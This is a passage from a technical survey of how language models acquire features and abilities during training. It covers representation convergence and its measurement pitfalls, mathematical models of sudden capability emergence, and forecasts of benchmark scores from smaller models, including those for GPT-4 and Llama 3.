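| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
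| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on particular words and word endings, and later it relied more on grammatical categories. Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off. A flat score can therefore hide a change in method, as the flat loss in the parity experiments hid progress towards a solution. The change could matter for unusual sentences, because a rule about plural nouns would work where a list of endings might fail.

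BLOOM's features also became more general. At 6 billion tokens, many features applied to only one language, including one that detected the main verb in English. Later the model had more features that worked across languages, including one for words meaning "boss". By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many of their most important agreement features. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those detected punctuation or brackets.

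The evidence for this progression is less direct than it appears from the numbers. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and estimated most effects from gradients instead of removing features one at a time. They also say that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret, which could make the model's early representations look simpler than they were.

### Expansion and compression

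Crosscoders track features one at a time. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, instead measured how many dimensions a model's activations occupy as a whole. They recorded the last layer's activations for thousands of texts and found the perpendicular directions along which these varied. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective dimension is

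RankMe = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure is 4 when four directions each have a quarter of the variance. It is about 2.6 when one direction has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, and 1 when one direction has all the variance.

In OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion, the loss fell almost continuously, but the effective dimension fell, rose and then fell again.

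| Phase | Effective dimension | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls rapidly | Produced repetitive text that ignored the context |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | Grows two- to threefold | Matched the statistics of short phrases more and more closely |
| Compression ("compression-seeking") | Falls | Improved sharply at answering factual questions |

The researchers measured how closely the models matched short phrases by comparing the models' next-token probabilities with those from a simple counting program. The program finds the longest run of recent tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts what came next. In 89 per cent of cases, that run was at most five tokens long. The models' probabilities were closest to the program's near the end of the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly after that, while accuracy on SciQ,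 a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. Compression might help a model answer factual questions, or longer training might cause both. A compressed model can still need the directions with little variance. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B, its SciQ accuracy dropped from 84 to 23 per cent, about what guessing would give. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85 per cent.

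A small linear model suggests why the phases occur. It learns common tokens first and spreads them out across the available dimensions. It learns rare tokens later and, because it has fewer dimensions than tokens, has to reuse directions for them. The largest directions grow fastest, so they account for a growing share of the variance. When Li and colleagues made all tokens equally common, or gave the model enough dimensions for all of them, the compression phase disappeared.

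The direction of change also depends on the training method used after pretraining. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the effective dimension grew as the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then shrank during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. This suggests that reinforcement learning made good answers more likely but reduced the variety of approaches the model would try.

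### Similar neighbours in separate models

If training tends to build features in a similar order, separately trained models may also end up with similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued for the much stronger hypothesis that networks trained on different data, even images and text, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which in this analogy correspond to text and images.

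Activations from different models are not directly comparable, because the models have different units. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each model places close together. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a harbour closest to photographs of a boat, a beach and a bridge. If a language model places the harbour's caption closest to the captions of the boat, the bridge and a market, the two models share two of three neighbours and score 0.67. Their comparison of language and vision models used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another.

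Huh and colleagues offer three main reasons for convergence. First, each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit a model that can do many tasks. Second, larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further. They accept that convergence is limited when the data carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

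Convergence would make future models easier to predict, because researchers who identified a feature in a small model could expect to find a counterpart in a larger one. Language models that agreed more with a vision model also scored higher on language tasks. Scores on a common-sense test rose linearly with agreement, while scores on primary-school maths problems stayed low and then rose steeply as agreement increased. The models with higher agreement also predicted text better, so it is unclear whether measuring agreement would improve a forecast based on loss alone. Convergence on the same representation also does not determine when a model will acquire a particular ability.

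### How similarity scores can mislead

The evidence for convergence depends heavily on the measure. Besides shared neighbours, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations match except for rotation and overall scale. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike.

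The first is width. With thousands of units and only about a thousand items, even unrelated activations will show some similarity by chance, and this similarity grows with the number of units. Scores based on shared neighbours are much less sensitive to width. For unrelated models, the expected score with ten neighbours and 1,024 items is 10 / 1,023, or about 1 per cent, at any width.

Deeper models are more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

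Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, which leaves the models unchanged but breaks the link between image and text. They repeated the whole comparison many times with shuffled captions and set a threshold t that only about 5 per cent of the resulting scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the observed score is below t. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 thus becomes 0.14. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the ability of the language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about the overall arrangement.

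In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the second half of that conclusion. They show that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

Agreement about neighbours also depends on the collection of items used to measure it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to a million and found a much weaker link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models. In a small collection, a terrier's nearest neighbours might be any other animals, but in a large one they might all be terriers, so the models would have to agree on finer details. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), agreement still rises with ability in newer models if the captions are clean and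 informative. Even then, a language model and a vision model agree much less than two language models or two vision models do.

More scale also does not seem to be the best way to increase agreement between representations. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, models of text and images learn the same representation apart from a rotation. One condition is that matching texts and images relate the same states of the world. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained with an objective other than next-token prediction, aligned better than language models 660 times larger. This supports the idea that a common representation exists, but suggests that next-token prediction approaches it slowly.

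### Similar representations, different answers

Comparing language models with each other avoids the problem of matching images with text. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in science, maths, common sense and popular misconceptions. They also compared untrained models, a control that any claim about learning should start with. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models. A high score can therefore come entirely from the architecture and the input, and training can make models less alike by this measure.

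The trained models were most similar in their earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models represent a question in similar ways but answer it in different ways. The evidence for the similarity is weaker than the evidence for the difference, because the untrained models scored almost as high as 0.875. In some tests, the researchers also compared only about 200 problems at a time, so the effect of width that Gröger's group described probably inflated the scores.

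The similarities between models may also be fairly superficial. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of them, while synonyms clustered in only one. This is more consistent with the models having learned which words occur together in similar training data than with their having a shared representation of reality.

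In Usama and Chang's tests, models with similar representations did not reliably give similar answers. Pairs of models had an average representational similarity (CKA) of 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different answers. In maths, however, models were more alike on problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on those that most of them failed (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. If further tests confirm this, knowing one model's method would help more in predicting another's answers in maths than in common-sense reasoning.

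## Mathematical models of sudden abilities

During training, a language model's loss falls almost smoothly, while some of its features and abilities appear abruptly. This can happen if the total loss is the sum of many small parts that drop at different times. Several mathematical models formalize this idea, but they differ in their explanations of why a single ability should appear suddenly and in what a forecaster would need to know to predict it.

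### Many jumps, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that networks learn in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one and some more.
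3. The frequencies at which predictions depend on the skills follow a power law.

If the skills are numbered from the most to the least frequent, the third assumption means that a random token depends on skill k with probability

p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where α is a positive constant. The number ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on only one skill, and that learning the skill reduces the average loss on its tokens from b to a. A network with the n most frequent skills then has the loss

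L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum of k^−(1+α) over the missing skills is close to the area under that curve from n onwards, which is n^−α / α. This gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

so the loss above the floor a falls as n^−α. The numbers are easiest to follow with α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1:

| Skills learned | Loss left | Drop in loss from the last skill |
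|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.000061 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.00000061 |

Learning the 100th skill eliminates the loss on every token that depends on it, but lowers the total loss by only 0.00006. The loss curve looks smooth on a graph, although it consists entirely of jumps.

In language models, α seems to be much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for the six smallest of the seven Pythia models they tested (the largest did not fit the trend). With that exponent, a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the remaining loss.

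### Why data has a different exponent

Michaud and colleagues relate skills to model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters can then hold ten times as many skills, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters.

For data, they assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A collection of D examples contains about D × p_k that depend on skill k, so the rarest skill the network can learn is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(1+α), the number of skills n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss above the floor falls as

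D^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 1, a model with a hundred times more parameters can hold a hundred times more skills, but training on a hundred times more data lets it learn only ten times more, because a skill ten times further down the list is a hundred times rarer. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Michaud and colleagues compared the exponents for size and data from earlier scaling studies, but found the results too messy to confirm or rule out the predicted relationship between them.

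### Five hundred parity problems

They then tested the model on a task with the structure it assumes. The task combined 500 versions of the parity problem, in which a network makes hidden progress before its accuracy rises. Each input had 100 binary digits and a marker for the version to solve. The answer depended on three of the digits, a different three for each version. The frequency of version k was proportional to k^−1.4, so α was 0.4.

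The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, with the more common versions generally dropping first, while the average loss fell as a power law. The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the measured exponent was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. One reason is that rare versions took less extra time than expected, since learning time grew as p^−0.81 rather than p^−1. But this would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35 by the same derivation.

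Michaud and colleagues built the assumed structure into the data, so their experiment shows that many small jumps can produce a power law, but not that they do so in language models.

### A search for skills in Pythia

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on each of about ten million tokens of real text. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. On most, it improved at several sizes, and the paper suggests this is because these tokens depend on several skills.

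This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp curve counts as evidence of one skill and a gradual curve as evidence of many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run per size. A better test would change only how often the training data requires one particular skill. The theory predicts about how much earlier or later the model should then learn that skill, and it would be wrong if that prediction failed.

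They also tried to list the skills of the smallest Pythia model. For each of 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated the gradient of the loss, then grouped tokens with similar gradients. They reasoned that predictions that use the same part of a network should require changes to the same weights. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers.

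If the groups correspond to skills, a logarithmic graph of their sizes against their ranks should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for other language models would imply a slope of −1.34, which fits just as well. On the parity task, where Michaud and colleagues knew the correct slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

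In principle, the quantization model can predict when a specific ability will appear. A forecaster would need to estimate how often the ability helps predict the training text and how many examples or parameters it takes to learn. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either for an ability such as translation.

### A plateau followed by a rapid rise

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly but does not explain why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found one explanation in a simple network with two layers of weights and no non-linear step between them. This network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other.

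The 2018 paper *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The training data can be split into independent patterns called modes. One mode separates animals from plants and links animals to movement. Another separates birds from fish. Each mode has a strength s, which increases with the share of the data it accounts for.

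Let a and b be the network's weights for one mode in the two layers. The network has fully learned the mode when their product equals s. During training, the weights change according to

τ × da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ × db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ sets the time scale. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows the curve

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is its starting value. At first both weights are small, so each gives the other little to build on. As they grow, they speed each other up, until the error s − ab becomes small and learning slows down again. The result is an S-shaped curve. The table shows how much of its final strength a mode has reached when τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001. The last column is for a network with a single layer of weights, starting from zero.

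| Time | Strong mode (s = 1) | Weak mode (s = 0.5) | Any mode, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 86% |
| 4 | 75% | 10% | 98% |
| 6 | 99% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% | 100% |

A network with two layers learns strong modes first, so it learns to distinguish animals from plants before birds from fish. With one layer, the network learns every mode at the same pace, and progress is fastest at the start.

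Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise. A mode takes about 2.2 τ/s to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength, whatever the value of u₀. Dividing u₀ by 1,000 delays this rise by about 3.5 τ/s. Anyone who knows s, u₀ and τ can therefore calculate when the network will learn a given mode.

The exact solution requires linear units, uncorrelated inputs, small starting weights and modes that do not interfere with each other. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a non-linear network trained on the same task, but they expect the match to depend on the problem. For a language model, nobody knows how to calculate the strength of a mode such as "translate into French", or whether such a mode exists. The explanation would fail for a given ability if changing the size of the starting weights did not change the length of the plateau.

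### From the first skill to the fifth

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, combine S-shaped learning with skills of different frequencies. In their model, each skill has its own pair of weights, and the strength of skill k after T steps, as a fraction of its final value S, is

1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) × e^(−2η p_k S T))

R₀ is the starting strength and η is the learning rate. The frequency p_k multiplies the time T, so a skill half as frequent takes twice as long to appear. Learning the N most frequent skills therefore takes time proportional to N^(1+α). If computing power C is size times time, it grows as N^(2+α), and the loss falls as C^(−α/(2+α)). With α = 1, a thousand times more computing power would divide the loss by about ten.

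A real network also has to learn which inputs matter for each skill, but the formula assumes this is already known. To correct for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single parity problem, which it learned about 22 times more slowly than the formula predicted. With this one correction, the formula predicted fairly well when the same kind of network would learn each of five problems that occurred with different frequencies. They made similar predictions for the amount of data and the network width, using estimates of 800 examples and four hidden units per skill.

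In a small transformer trained on five problems with α = 0.9, the kth skill appeared after a time proportional to k^1.9, so the fifth took about 21 times as long as the first. The formula predicts when named skills appear, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The skills were equally hard and did not depend on each other, and the researchers had set their frequencies. Even then, the two-layer network took longer to finish learning a skill than the formula predicted, and in some runs with limited width it learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one.

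### When every part has to work

An ability can also seem sudden because it needs several skills at once. The mathematics resembles that of all-or-nothing scoring, with skills in place of tokens. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe a simple version in which a network has the same small chance p of learning each skill at every step and never forgets one. The probability that it has all n skills after t steps is then

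(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

| Steps (p = 0.01) | One skill | Five skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| 400 | 98% | 91% | 83% |

Abilities that need more skills appear later and more steeply, but the delay grows slowly with the number of skills. The probability of having an ability reaches one half after 69 steps if it needs one skill, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. A network still learning basic skills could therefore gain many complex abilities in a fairly short time.

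Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a large or small circle or triangle in red or blue, and the training data contained only four of the eight combinations. By about the 20th pass through the data, the networks had learned to produce combinations that differed from the training images in one property, and by about the 40th, one that differed in two. The ability to draw a small blue triangle appeared suddenly when the researchers multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size, but progress looked smooth when they added them. Colour was the last property the network learned, which delayed the whole combination.

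If researchers can list the skills a specific ability needs and track each one, the formula predicts when that ability will appear. It fails if a network has every skill but cannot combine them. This happened in another experiment by Okawa and colleagues, in which a network trained on a different set of images drew small triangles when asked for small circles, although it had seen both shapes. They also warn against applying their results directly to large models.

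Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a different conclusion about combinations of skills without multiplying success rates. They assume that understanding a piece of text requires a random set of skills, that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that errors on those questions closely track the excess loss (the part of the loss above the floor). They prove that if the excess loss halves, a model's competence at pairs of skills is at least what the same method had guaranteed for single skills before.

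Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent of texts. If the texts are joined at random into pairs, at most 10 per cent of the pairs contain an error. Each pair requires twice as many skills as a single text, and these skills can also be grouped at random into pairs. The earlier calculation for single skills then applies to pairs of skills. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, two such increases extend the guarantee to sets of four skills.

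Most of these combinations cannot have appeared in training. Ten thousand skills form more than 400 trillion sets of four, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must have learned to combine skills in new ways. But the theorem does not predict a sudden jump in ability. Arora and Goyal call the process "slow emergence" and say that their theory cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within a particular area such as mathematics. The theory therefore cannot predict when a specific ability will appear. If a model violated the theorem's guarantee, at least one assumption would be false. This is difficult to check because calculating the excess loss requires an estimate of how unpredictable the text is to people, which nobody can get from the text alone.

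### Links that join into a cluster

Percolation theory studies how random links connect separate points. If a large number of points have an average of c links each, and c is below 1, the links form only small clusters. Above 1, one giant cluster appears and grows quickly. The share γ of all points that belong to it satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies this to language models by treating skills as points. A model can combine two skills if a path of links joins them, which in practice means that both belong to the giant cluster. The probability that two random skills are joined is about γ².

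| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant cluster | Pairs the model can combine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

Increasing the links per skill from 0.9 to 1.5 thus raises the share of combinations the model can perform from almost none to a third, although each new link is like the ones before. A test that mixes tasks of several difficulty levels gives a smoother curve because its score averages several such rises. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) uses a similar analysis, in which two learned skills are linked if they occur in the same text.

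*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of theory with experiments. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words belong together. In this language, a man can walk and be tall, but a telephone cannot walk. The permitted combinations form a network linking things to their properties, and the model sees more of these links as training continues. Once the transformers had learned the grammar and the rules, their performance on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. When the researchers changed the structure of the data, the moment of improvement shifted in the way percolation theory predicted.

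The theory predicts more than the shape of a curve, but it requires a complete map of the possible links, which exists only for artificial languages. It also assumes that links form more or less at random and that the ability depends on connecting distant points. The theory would be wrong about a particular ability if that ability appeared well before the links joined up, or if changing the number of possible links did not change when the ability improved.

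Lubana and colleagues also suggest a way to forecast abilities without such a map. If performance on several tasks improves together, researchers can look for a structure the tasks share and design a test for it. In a later training run, progress on that test might show when performance on the tasks is about to improve.

### Which assumptions hold in real models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* gives some support to the assumption that skills are discrete. It reports abrupt changes both in Pythia's abilities and in the loss on individual output digits of an artificial task. But this evidence comes from a few simple tasks, and the crosscoder studies found that some features in Pythia form gradually. The assumption is therefore reasonable for certain skills, such as copying, but has not been shown to hold for everything a model learns.

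The evidence for a fixed order of learning is weaker. Runs of the artificial task with different seeds learned the output digits in different orders, but this does not contradict the quantization model, because each digit was equally frequent. The Pythia runs are a more serious problem. All ten runs of a given size used the same collection of text, so the frequency of each skill was the same across runs, yet the abilities appeared at very different times and sometimes not at all. At best, frequency determines only the average time at which an ability appears.

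Skills also differ in difficulty, as different versions of the artificial task show. A model could therefore learn a rare but easy skill before a common but difficult one. This cannot happen under the quantization model if every skill needs the same number of examples.

Models can replace methods they have learned as well as add new ones. In the crosscoder study of verb agreement, Pythia kept changing its method after its accuracy had levelled off. A formula that treats skills as permanent and independent cannot describe this. The idea that an ability needs several parts at once has better support, because transferring the attention patterns of 16 heads to an earlier checkpoint had more effect than transferring those of fewer heads. Nobody tested whether the effects of these heads multiply.

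The S-shaped curve also has indirect support. In the artificial tasks, pushing attention towards the right positions from the start removed the plateau. The formula for deep linear networks would predict the same result if the push raises the starting value u₀, but attention is not linear, so this is only an analogy.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, published in 2026, treats performance as a function of data, model size and training steps, rather than modelling separate skills. It defines emergent intelligence by the value performance approaches as all three grow without limit. Scaling laws then describe how quickly performance approaches that value. The paper proves that a limiting network exists only if later layers become more and more alike and do not magnify the differences between inputs. By this criterion, networks built like GPT-2 have emergent intelligence, but those built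 like GPT-1 do not. The criterion could help in choosing an architecture, but the limit cannot be used to predict when a finite model will learn a skill such as translation.

These theories also make different predictions about training time. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* predicts that the error further training can remove falls exponentially with the number of steps, while the quantization model predicts a power law. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured power-law exponents of 0.037 to 0.06, somewhat below the 0.077 that their quantization model implies. These measurements do not establish which theory is right, because the exponential law applies to a fixed collection of data, whereas each new step in pretraining also brings new data.

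Zhao points out that several incompatible idealised models can fit the same observation. S-shaped learning, multiplied success rates and percolation can all produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so a good fit to a test-score curve is little evidence for any one of them. Experiments that change the proposed cause would be more informative. Larger starting weights should shorten the plateau if layers are building on each other. Extra practice on the weakest component should make the whole ability appear earlier if success rates multiply, and new examples that connect separate groups of skills should help most if the ability depends on percolation. Each experiment would need to be repeated with many random seeds to rule out chance.

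## Forecasts of abilities and of individual answers

None of these theories can yet predict how large a language model must be to acquire a particular ability. Forecasters usually ignore the mechanism and extrapolate from smaller models, which are cheap to train and test.

The strictest test of an extrapolation is to record a prediction before the large model exists and compare it with the result later. More often, researchers take models that already exist, fit a curve to the small ones and check it against the large ones. Success here is weaker evidence, because the researchers may know roughly how the large models scored when they choose the formula, the benchmarks and the runs to leave out. A curve fitted to all the models, including the large ones, only describes existing results and does not test a forecast.

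### GPT-4's loss and its programming score

The best-known forecast recorded in advance is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It used a scaling law fitted to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no numerical error.

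It also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model has to write a short Python function. The pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power C, OpenAI fitted the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its forecasts before training finished, using only information from before the run. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where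 GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was a real forecast over a long range, but it predicted a slightly unusual quantity, the average logarithm of the pass rate. If a model has pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent on two problems, the ordinary average is 50 per cent, while averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 30 per cent. A more important limitation is that the formula cannot include problems that smaller models never solve, which is where an ability they lack entirely would show up first. OpenAI therefore showed that it could predict how an existing ability would grow, which is easier than predicting a new one.

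OpenAI also reported that a trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can tell if someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing £100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning £10, and he wins. The bet was still a bad one, but a model may answer that he was right to take it because he won. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

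### Computing power to loss, then loss to accuracy

OpenAI could leave out problems that small models never solved, but on many tests nearly all the small models score close to chance. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a way round this, which Meta applied to a multiple-choice science test called ARC Challenge. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Meta forecast its score in two steps:

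1. Using small models trained with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, Meta fitted a line relating computing power to the loss on the correct answers.
2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. For this step it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more computing power.

Some invented numbers show why the second step needs the older models. Suppose the loss on the correct answers is 1.20 at 10^20 FLOPs and falls by 0.15 with every tenfold increase in computing power. Suppose also that accuracy on a test with four options follows

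accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 0.7)))

| Training FLOPs | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.20 | 26% |
| 10^21 | 1.05 | 27% |
| 10^22 | 0.90 | 34% |
| 10^23 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 10^24 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 10^25 | 0.45 | 94% |

Many different S-shaped curves pass close to the first three points, so a forecaster with only those points could not tell where accuracy would start to rise sharply, even though the loss already follows a clear line. Results from a few larger models, even from another family, determine the rest of the accuracy curve.

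An error in the first step carries over into the second. If the loss fell by only 0.13 per tenfold increase beyond 10^22 FLOPs, accuracy would be 73 per cent instead of 80 at 10^24 FLOPs, and 90 instead of 94 at 10^25. The error in the loss is larger at 10^25, but it affects accuracy less because the curve has flattened.

Meta's forecast was only slightly below the final score, even though the flagship model used about 3,800 times more computing power than any of the small models. The second step required a much shorter extrapolation, because the largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the flagship's computing power. But Meta had to assume that loss and accuracy are related in the same way in both model families, which had different training data and tokens. ARC Challenge is also a single test, and an easy one for a model of this size, so the forecast was on the flat part of the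 curve.

### The probability of the wrong options

Meta's first step involves only the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5.

A better model can therefore score lower on a question. A small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, with the rest spread over other continuations of the text. A larger model might raise these to 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the score has dropped from one to zero.

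*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the score on each question tracked training computation, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. It was above 0.75 for only about 40 per cent when the score was the probability of the correct answer relative to the listed options. Marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which can smooth out apparent jumps, did not restore them, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

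Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole test. But they measured single questions, and an average can be more regular than its parts. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2025 study from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found that measures such as log-probability closely predicted average accuracy within a set of similarly trained models (R² above 0.95). The wrong options therefore convincingly explain why individual questions are hard to forecast, but it is less clear how much they worsen a forecast of the total score.

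One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of each wrong option separately. This might work because these probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct answer, but they can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct answer.

### Abilities that small models do not yet show

The methods described so far need at least some models that score above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied how to forecast an ability when no available model does. They found that finetuning, here further training on examples of the task, lets weaker models score above chance, and that the more examples a model gets, the weaker it can be. Forecasters can therefore measure a threshold in small finetuned models and work out where it would be without finetuning.

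They describe performance by a flat line followed by a slope:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance level, A is the steepness of the slope, and E is the loss below which the ability appears. The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^a + c

with constants k, a and c. For instance, suppose that a is 1 and that models rise above chance at a loss of 2.20 with 6,400 examples, 2.15 with 1,600 and 2.10 with 400. Each time the number of examples falls by a factor of four, the threshold moves down by 0.05. Three more such steps lead to about six examples, roughly what a user might put in a prompt, and to a threshold of 1.95. The forecast is that models will begin to do the task from a prompt once their pretraining loss falls below 1.95.

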